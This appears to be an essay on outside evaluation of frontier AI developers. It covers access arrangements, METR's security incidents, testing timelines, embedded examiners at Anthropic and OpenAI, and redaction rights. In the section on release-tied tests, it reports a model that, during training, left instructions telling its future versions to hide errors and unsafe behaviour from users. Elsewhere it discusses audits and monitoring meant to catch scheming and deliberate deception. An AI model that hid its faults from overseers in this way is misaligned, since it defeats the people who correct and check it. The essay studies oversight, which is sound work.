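| What leaks | Interface | Enclave | Isolated room | Embedded examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
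| Behaviour, through saved answers | High | Medium; low if only scores leave | Low | Low |
| Architecture | Low; medium with log-probabilities | Low to medium | High | High |
| Training methods | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Dangerous outputs | High if safeguards are off | Medium; low if only scores leave | Medium | Medium |
| Knowledge of weaknesses | Medium | High if the host can't see the prompts | Medium | High |

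The setups that best prevent examiners from copying the model's behaviour tend to reveal the most about how it works. Examiners in an isolated room can take out very few answers, but they may spend weeks studying the model's structure. Examiners who use an interface can save every answer but learn little about the structure. The room therefore suits a host that mainly fears distillation, while an interface or an enclave suits one that mainly fears revealing its methods.

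### Thieves who go after the examiner

An honest examiner can still lose the host's secrets to someone else. On 31 August, METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents at the organisation.

In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to reach publicly available models. A researcher had put the key on a personal cloud machine running a web application, and a fault in the application silently switched off its login check. The attackers used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 worth of free credits that METR had received from the model's developer.

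METR didn't notice sooner because its tests often involve huge numbers of requests and odd error messages. It also wasn't paying for the credits, so it didn't see the theft on a bill, and it had no way to set a spending limit on keys of this kind. Any host that exempts examiners from its usual checks has a serious problem, because a thief can hide among traffic that would look suspicious on any other account.

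In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to advanced models. They probed METR's public systems using AI agents and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a route into a database of unpublished results, which contained some sensitive model outputs that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault. The attackers had probed the same route in passing, but METR believes they neither discovered the fault nor saw any private data.

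The damage was limited partly because METR separates its information by sensitivity, and the researcher whose key leaked had no access to sensitive material. METR keeps hidden chains of thought, unreleased models and models without safeguards in a more restricted class, and facts about architecture, training and release dates in the most restricted one. But sensitive outputs had still ended up in the wrong database, which shows that such a system can fail through an ordinary mistake. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public services to a separate system, made its credentials expire sooner and begun monitoring keys for unusual use.

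METR wrote this account itself, though its security consultants checked the findings on the March theft. METR also showed the text to several of the companies it works with and made minor wording changes after their comments. Other examiners may have had similar incidents without publishing them, so METR's disclosure isn't a good reason to think it is less secure than they are.

Stored transcripts may become a more attractive target as developers make direct distillation harder. IBTimes UK reports Anthropic's claim that, on early evidence, its new safeguards cut harvested data by 90 to 99 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) says foreign developers have also been buying records of conversations from legitimate accounts. An examiner's archive could be worth more than these records if it includes full chains of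 thought or answers from models without safeguards. The examiner can reduce the danger by deleting transcripts after a test, but this makes the findings harder to defend later.

### What the companies ask for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, sets out its practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It supports outside testing where appropriate, as a complement to the companies' own work. It says examiners should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and that companies should protect training data and model weights. Examiners should also show that they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive it.

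The METR incidents support the demand for security checks before access. A host that lends out a model without safeguards has good reason to ask who can reach the key, how long it lasts and who would notice if someone stole it. Anthropic also reports that security research programmes were among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, so a host can't assume that everyone who applies as a researcher really is one. But strict checks favour large, established examiners, and the Frontier Model Forum itself says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure work.

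The rule about minimum information is harder to apply. Giving people only the information they need is ordinary security practice, but examiners often don't know what a test will need until they find something unexpected. If the host alone decides what is necessary, it can use the rule to hide a problem, just as it could by rejecting an examiner's tools. The examiner should at least be able to record each refusal, so that readers can see which questions the test couldn't address.

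### Safeguards from other industries

Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use. They consider leaks by examiners unlikely. Their suggestions include:

- screening staff and escorting visitors;
- letting examiners read sensitive documents only in a room on the host's premises;
- issuing temporary accounts that switch themselves off;
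- recording which files each person opens;
- dividing duties so that nobody has more access than the job requires.

In support, Charnock and colleagues cite material from several regulators, including the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, and Britain's medicines regulator. This material shows that organisations with valuable secrets routinely let outsiders in under such controls, so outside access to AI models would not be a reckless departure from normal practice. It doesn't show how often the controls prevented a leak. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that a member of the host's staff act as a liaison and coordinate the test, mainly to save the host's time. If the liaison also handled every request for information, one person would know everything the examiners had received, which could help with security.

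Dividing duties seems the most useful of these measures for an AI test. One examiner could read the chains of thought while another studied the internals, and neither would need to know the training methods. A third, who had seen none of this, could prepare the files that leave the site. Dividing the work this way would reduce what any one person could steal or remember, but it could weaken the test, because the person who notices a strange answer may need to look at the internals to explain it. With a team of four and one week on site, a strict division would probably weaken the test too much.

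It also protects the host only if the examiners don't pool what they know after they go home. A contract can deter domestic auditors from doing this, but the staff of a foreign government's institute may have a duty to tell their superiors everything they learned. In that case the host should decide what to show the team as if one person would see and remember all of it.

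## One test or continuing access

A host also has to decide how long an examiner will have access. Some examiners test one version of a model once, and others test each new model shortly before its release. A few have continuous access, which lets them return to a question after the model is updated. Embedded examiners can also study models that the company never releases.

The length of access matters because hosts change their models often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true.

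### What survives an update

If an examiner shows that version A of a model can write a working attack, that stays true of A, and a more capable version B can probably write one too. A failure by A gives little information about B. A claim that safeguards hold can become false without any change to the model, because someone may find a new jailbreak the next day. Claims about the developer's practices usually stay true longest, since companies replace their models more often than their procedures.

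| Arrangement | What stays valid after the model changes | What the examiner must check again |
|---|---|---|
| One test | Abilities and flaws shown in the tested version | Almost everything about the new version |
| A test of each release | Comparisons between the versions already tested | Abilities and safeguards of the next release |
| Continuous access | The record of how results changed from version to version | Old tests on the new version, and any abilities they don't cover |
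| Embedded examiners | Findings about how the host trains, monitors and approves models, until it changes those practices | Each new model, including internal ones |

Continuing access can also let examiners correct their first conclusions. CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its staff understand the system before they attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they first thought the two flaws they found were useless to an attacker. They learned how to combine the flaws with a hijacking technique only after further work. If the test had ended a few days earlier, CAISI might have reported both flaws as harmless.

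Tests tied to releases can miss what happens during training. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for its release in July 2026 and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models, according to its *Scheming research*. OpenAI later reported that during training, Sol had begun leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Both findings can be right because Apollo only compared Sol's risk with that of other models, but an examiner would have needed the training records to see what OpenAI found.

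### How long examiners have had

Outside testers had GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. Most of the later periods on record were much shorter, as miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, shows:

| Model | Release | Examiner | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
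| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 8 days |

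The author compiled this list with an AI model and only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. Most entries quote the examiner's report or a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o confirms that its testers had access from early March to late June 2024, including several weeks after the launch. The list also omits tests whose length nobody disclosed, so the tests on it may not be typical.

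Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. None of the tests in the table clearly lasted that long. METR's test of GPT-5 came closest. METR received the model four weeks before release and worked on it for three of those weeks.

A short access period can leave an examiner unable to give a formal assessment. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release and a second two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Declining was more useful to readers than a hurried all-clear would have been.

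Examiners may also get a different version from the one users receive. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a warning from the early test of GPT-4 that the examiners would need to test the final version and fine-tune it themselves before they could reliably judge its dangerous abilities. OpenAI's practice had improved by the time of o3. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said it had given examiners both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

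### A yearly visit in 2026

Suppose a foreign institute is allowed to visit Anthropic once a year, and it visits in the first week of February 2026 to test Claude Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February. By 5 November, Anthropic had released at least seven more models (Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), some only to selected users.

Anthropic also had models used only internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that METR learned about, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Training ended in July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3, and September to October for Model 4. The institute would therefore have tested only one of eleven models. The real number of unseen versions is higher than ten, because developers also use unfinished checkpoints and special variants.

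If the institute had tested all these releases, it would have seen eight of the eleven, but the three it missed were probably among the strongest. It would also have had little time for other work, because testing seven new models for 20 business days each would have taken 28 of the 39 weeks.

An examiner who sees only public releases may also misjudge how fast the host is advancing. Haiku 5.5's system card estimated that Anthropic was progressing at 1.7 times its earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer, unreleased models. The uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes both figures. But Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in progress with Mythos, with the old pace otherwise unchanged.

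METR has tried to close this gap by assessing whole companies instead of single models, a plan it described in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered both internal and public models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies released in the meantime. Models can still be missed if the interval between assessments is too long. If Anthropic had shown only its newest model each time, assessments in mid-August and mid-November could have covered Model 2 and Model 4 but would have missed Model 3.

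### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

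Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Examiners in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR was the only examiner in it in October.

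METR also carried out an 11-week study, from 12 August to 29 October, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work began well before the embedding programme and was separate from it. METR received data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, but it described its supply of information as "relatively narrow", and Anthropic denied a small number of its requests. Embedded examiners should depend less on such requests because they can search internal systems themselves and ask nearby staff what a document means.

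### OpenAI's first four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its own programme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds some of the tasks:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.
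- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It also intends to carry out a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests after training for gaps and possible improvements.
- Goodfire will study model internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

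Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal an attempt. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide training data, test results, monitoring systems, selected unreleased models and computing power for independent experiments.

Six people working 40 hours a week for about 17 weeks have roughly 4,080 person-hours, 17 times as many as the blue team had in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game. Apollo's team should therefore be able to investigate its four claims in some depth, though only for the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to.

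OpenAI may also withhold material because sharing it is technically infeasible or would compromise security or intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest others.

### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' scopes are very narrow. She adds that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

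Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, accused the company of quietly retreating from the pledge. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he may have a grievance. But he also knows better than most people what outside investigators need.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. OpenAI also cites its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. Mowshowitz accepts that the programme may satisfy the accord, but not Altman's pledge.

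The critics are right about the pledge, since companies don't usually limit employees to speaking with approved colleagues or bar them from reading ordinary company messages. METR's position at Anthropic is much closer to what Altman described. OpenAI's terms are more generous in one respect, though, because they include source code where an evaluation needs it, while Anthropic withholds its models' architecture.

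Narrow access may be enough to test a claim about one training run, but it is poorly suited to finding problems that nobody thought to include in the agreement. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many researchers believe that permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They might have if they had been watching that evaluation, but an observer assigned to a different model probably wouldn't have noticed anything.

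### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes this kind of auditing, and staff of METR and Apollo contributed to the paper, so some contributors stand to gain work from such audits.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
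| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an API, with filters on or off; limited documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting, and gaps between policy and practice |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, automated monitoring, internal communications about safety | Subtler errors, undisclosed training and some deliberate deception |
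| AAL-4 | Continuous | Weights, training data and hardware open to inspection | Any deception large enough to matter |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's internal tests, check whether staff follow the written rules, and compare the tested model with the one in use.

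AAL-4 is designed for cases where the company may be trying to deceive its auditors. Several teams, chosen independently of one another, would inspect buildings at short notice and interview staff. They would take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, use logs that reveal any alteration, and offer rewards to employees who report undeclared computing power. Brundage and colleagues call the result "treaty-grade" confirmation. In January 2026 they thought it might be feasible by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

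METR's access at Anthropic seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3. It goes beyond a few months of interviews and sampled records, but AAL-3 would also require white-box access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. OpenAI's agreements come close to AAL-2 in depth but cover less of the company. Neither arrangement could rule out determined deception by the host, which would worry a rival state most.

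### Access that the law can demand

Anthropic and OpenAI admit these examiners voluntarily, but the European Commission can demand access. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

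The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It has to give its reasons and a deadline. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

To an American developer, the Commission is a foreign examiner whose power comes from the European market. A company that wants to sell there can't decline a test just because it dislikes the terms, although it can challenge a decision in court. A state that keeps a model for its own military has much less to fear, because the Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military purposes.

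Under Article 92, the Commission has to justify each evaluation and may have to begin again after a major update, so it doesn't have continuing access to a company's models. The Act's duties apply to models that providers place on the European market, so a model used only inside an American company will often fall outside them. METR's six people can therefore study models that the Commission probably can't, but Anthropic can end their access without breaking the law.

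### What standing access costs

The familiar danger is capture, in which an examiner gradually adopts the host's view of what matters. Examiners who share an office and assumptions with the host's staff may stop asking awkward questions. METR has shown that it can criticise a company it works with closely. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a staff survey. But METR wrote the review before its staff moved into Anthropic's offices.

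Funding can also compromise an examiner's independence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but companies give it access and free use of their models. That free use can be worth a lot, as the theft of METR's key showed. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks its assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The refusal is evidence of some independence, but an examiner that writes mainly for the host's own researchers is poorly placed to act as a public check.

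The hosts also choose their examiners. Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. These measures would reduce financial conflicts of interest, but they wouldn't remove an examiner's fear of losing access. An organisation whose research depends on being invited back next year has a reason to hold back some criticism, even if nobody threatens it.

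Standing access exposes more secrets on both sides. METR has agreed to work at OpenAI while six of its staff work inside Anthropic, a direct competitor. It could assign different people to each company, but would then need more staff. The examiner's own secrets are also at risk, because a company can usually read what is on the laptops it issues. METR's staff should therefore keep their most sensitive questions and early suspicions on their own machines.

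There is also far more material than six people can read. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while six researchers who also have to design their own tests will spend most of their time keeping up. Bank examiners also have legal authority, which METR lacks.

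As Krell says, six people can't audit all of Anthropic, but they can be useful without reading everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, monitoring fast-changing ones automatically, and holding extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. The embedded staff could then concentrate on the cases that software flags and the questions that only a conversation can answer.

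A foreign examiner is unlikely to be stationed inside the company, because the host would have to show it so much. But it could ask the host to agree in advance to tests beyond the annual visit after certain events, such as a new release, the first internal use of a stronger model, or the removal of a safeguard. The host would have to report the internal events itself, so the examiner could miss one without knowing it. Still, in the example of the February visit, ten models would have gone untested even if an honest host had followed the yearly schedule exactly.

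## Who decides what examiners may publish

Most people learn about a test only from what the examiner publishes, and the host usually has some control over that. This control is a bigger problem when the examiner has more access. A tester with an ordinary account can publish almost everything it saw, but the host may be willing to make public very little of what an embedded examiner saw.

Hosts have four main powers over a report. They can require approval before publication, redact information in listed categories, redact anything that isn't already public, or control what their staff may tell the examiner. One agreement may include several of these.

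### What readers can infer under each power

A host with a right of approval can block a report or ask for changes until it is satisfied. OpenAI had this right over METR's review of the gpt-oss experiment, and Anthropic has it over examiners in the lowest of its three tiers. If the examiner is honest, a published finding is still evidence about the model it describes, but readers can't treat the published reports as a fair sample. Suppose examiners run 20 tests and find serious problems in five, and the hosts block four of those five reports. Readers then see 16 reports, only one of which describes a serious problem, so the rate of serious problems appears to be about 6 per cent instead of 25. Readers could tell that four reports were missing only if they knew that 20 tests had taken place.

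If the host may remove only listed kinds of information, readers know roughly what kind of information is missing. For METR's embedded team at Anthropic, the list includes customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A reader can infer that Anthropic had no right to cut an account of an accident merely because it was embarrassing, but this depends on how narrowly the company reads its list. For example, legal privilege mainly protects confidential dealings with lawyers, but a company could stretch it by having its lawyers run an internal investigation.

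If a company can redact anything non-public, it can redact nearly everything an examiner sees there. Readers may still get the examiner's conclusion, but they have to judge it without most of the evidence.

The host can limit what a report contains before anyone writes it by restricting staff testimony. If the host chooses which employees the examiner meets, or which of their remarks the examiner may use, the omissions are not visible in the report the way redactions are. Readers can infer nothing from a lack of staff testimony unless the examiner describes the restrictions.

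Examiners who fear losing access may also soften their own reports, and no clause about redaction would reveal this.

### The examiner's counter-rights

Examiners can negotiate rights of their own, and four of these matter most to readers.

The least demanding right for examiners is to disclose that the host redacted something, preferably by marking each cut where it occurs. Without the marks, readers may mistake an argument with a redacted step for a weak one.

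The examiner helps readers more by saying whether its conclusions depend on the missing material. Readers can then ignore cuts that don't affect the conclusions, and they know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

An examiner may also have the right to dispute a redaction publicly, but not to reveal what the host removed. Readers therefore learn only that the two sides disagree and perhaps why. The right probably works mainly as a deterrent, since a company that invites an examiner in to gain public trust won't want that examiner complaining about censorship.

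The examiner can withdraw if cuts would make its report misleading. This helps readers only if the examiner may say that it withdrew. Otherwise, readers see no report and can't tell whether the examiner withdrew or the test never took place.

### METR's earlier reviews

In October 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the removed material affected METR's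 disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had removed relatively little and had marked each cut in the text. The cuts covered technical details of how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that the information could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and found the redactions justified on balance.

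Some of the missing material did matter to METR's assessment, namely figures on how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information. Anthropic said in its final report that it had given METR an estimate and some details, but it did not publish them, which METR thought was appropriate. Readers therefore had most of the argument, a list of its gaps, and the opinion of a reviewer who had read the missing parts. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low.

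The exchange of drafts also changed what readers saw. METR raised 17 minor and six significant issues in an earlier version of its review, but nine minor and three significant ones in the published version. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime, which is good, but it means a published review can understate how many faults the examiner found. Readers know about it in this case only because METR gave both sets of numbers.

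A report with no redactions can tell readers less than a heavily redacted one, because it can omit evidence without marking the omission. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had a section on automated research, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions there to comment on. Yet the section relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research, and a survey of how employees used the models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing in May 2026. Anthropic summarised the results, and METR didn't review whether it was right to leave out the rest. An ordinary reader would have seen no sign that anything was missing.

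METR's pilot study of several companies, the Frontier Risk Report, came out on 19 May 2026, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Under its terms, a company's participation could end without any public announcement. This probably made it easier to recruit companies for a voluntary, untried study. But readers who see which companies stayed can't tell whether another one dropped out, or whether METR had found something bad there. A heavily redacted chapter on such a company would have told them more.

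### METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR's 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research raised the same problems on a larger scale. METR published the results on 5 November 2026, a week after the study ended. METR is small for such a task, with fewer than 50 full-time staff according to CNBC (2026).

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's text in German. Besides figures on training and computing power, Anthropic gave the team the benchmark scores of internal models, its own analyses of the acceleration and its forecasts for future models.

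METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The best-documented evidence was that benchmark scores were rising, by METR's estimate, 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain this. It thought most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

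METR said the estimate might be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, or too high because the benchmark measure favours tasks with checkable answers or because Anthropic's progress in its early years had been unusually slow. Members of the team also disagreed with each other. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions limited how far METR could explain its more detailed estimates.

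One pair of figures shows what readers are missing. According to The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet METR's estimate for the company's progress was only a doubling. Both figures could be right if AI sped up some of the work and left the rest alone. If a share p of the work became 12 times faster and the remainder didn't change, the overall speed-up would be

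1 / (1 − p + p/12),

which equals 2 when p is about 55 per cent. The employees may also have overestimated their own productivity, since their answers came from interviews and informal polls. To choose between these explanations, a reader would need to know what was holding back the rest of the work. METR reported no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said that its view of the various bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

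Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and to publish its high-level conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic removed a large part of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss, and said that the table and other notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

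METR objected to the result in its own report, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the evidence together. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR thinks it should on such an important question. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty, because two careful researchers with the same data might have published different numbers.

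### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic withheld the details of what was driving the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still weighing the pros and cons. He also said that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, and that many of them matched his own.

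The second reason is serious. If a training method doubled a company's rate of progress, publishing it could help every competitor accelerate too. But the same argument would justify removing almost any explanation of fast progress, and outsiders can't check whether a given cut contained a usable method or only an awkward fact. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It isn't obvious how this affected the redactions, since investors might welcome faster progress while regulators worried about it.

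The redactions also affect whether outsiders can hold Anthropic to its own rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models. McCandlish, the officer responsible for that policy, said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood. If the two assessments disagreed, readers would have little basis for choosing between them without the redacted evidence.

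### Cotra's case for transparent evidence

Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued that examiners should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She was writing for herself and not for METR. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI.
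2. The companies' claims about this risk are therefore too vague for an examiner to verify or disprove.
3. What the world needs first is much more concrete evidence about the risk and how companies manage it.
4. Outside scientists can use that evidence only if they can see it.

Cotra accepts that readers will have to trust examiners not to lie, but she doesn't want readers to also have to trust examiners' judgment on hard scientific questions.

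She expects three benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves, an exchange they find legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who gain much less from rapid progress, could help set standards. Readers could tell competent examiners from lenient ones.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some support to the last point. METR disclosed that the investigators had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cited this admission and the investigators' six days on site to argue that the study was incomplete. A short statement of METR's conclusions would not have given critics these details.

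Cotra acknowledges that examiners have limited time and that companies will redact their intellectual property. The Hugging Face report includes an appendix explaining its methods, but not the prompts or the code.

McCandlish's reply applies most to Cotra's first benefit, because details that let a competitor copy a safety method might also let it copy a way of training stronger models. But the details that help with safety are often different from those that help with training stronger models. A description of how a company monitors its agents, including how many incidents it caught and missed, would help others make their models safer but not much more capable. An explanation of why training became twice as efficient would mainly help them build more capable models. Cotra's argument is therefore convincing for evidence about safeguards, but much less so for evidence about the causes of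 rapid progress, which METR's November assessment examined.

A delay might resolve some of these disputes. If algorithmic progress is as fast as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, most training secrets should lose value within a few years. A host could promise to release redacted evidence after, say, two years, unless an independent reader agreed that it was still dangerous. The release would come too late to influence decisions about current models, but it would let outsiders check whether the examiner's judgment was sound. A company that expected this check would also have more reason to redact sparingly.

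### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside examiners should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In a Reuters report carried by the Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two unnamed people said that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some examiners had progressed by 8 October.

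Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that examiners it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved a right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, but that it normally redacts confidential information and lets examiners disclose whether it made major cuts. Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar an examiner from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause may let the company make modest redactions or veto publication, depending on how much the contract treats as confidential.

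The terms that the companies later announced differ considerably:

| Arrangement | What the host may do to the report | What the examiner may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | Withhold approval | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | Redact, but not block publication | Can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR's embedded team) | Redact narrowly defined categories | Can explain and dispute redactions without revealing what they contain |
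| METR's November assessment | Redact anything non-public | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether the findings depend on it |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Request redaction of confidential information, including evidence | How the redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

METR's terms as an embedded examiner were much better than those for its November assessment, which began before the new terms. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. But a narrow list of restricted material gives readers more evidence only if the disputed material isn't on it. An explanation of Anthropic's faster progress might well involve model architecture, which is on the list and which the embedded team can't see anyway.

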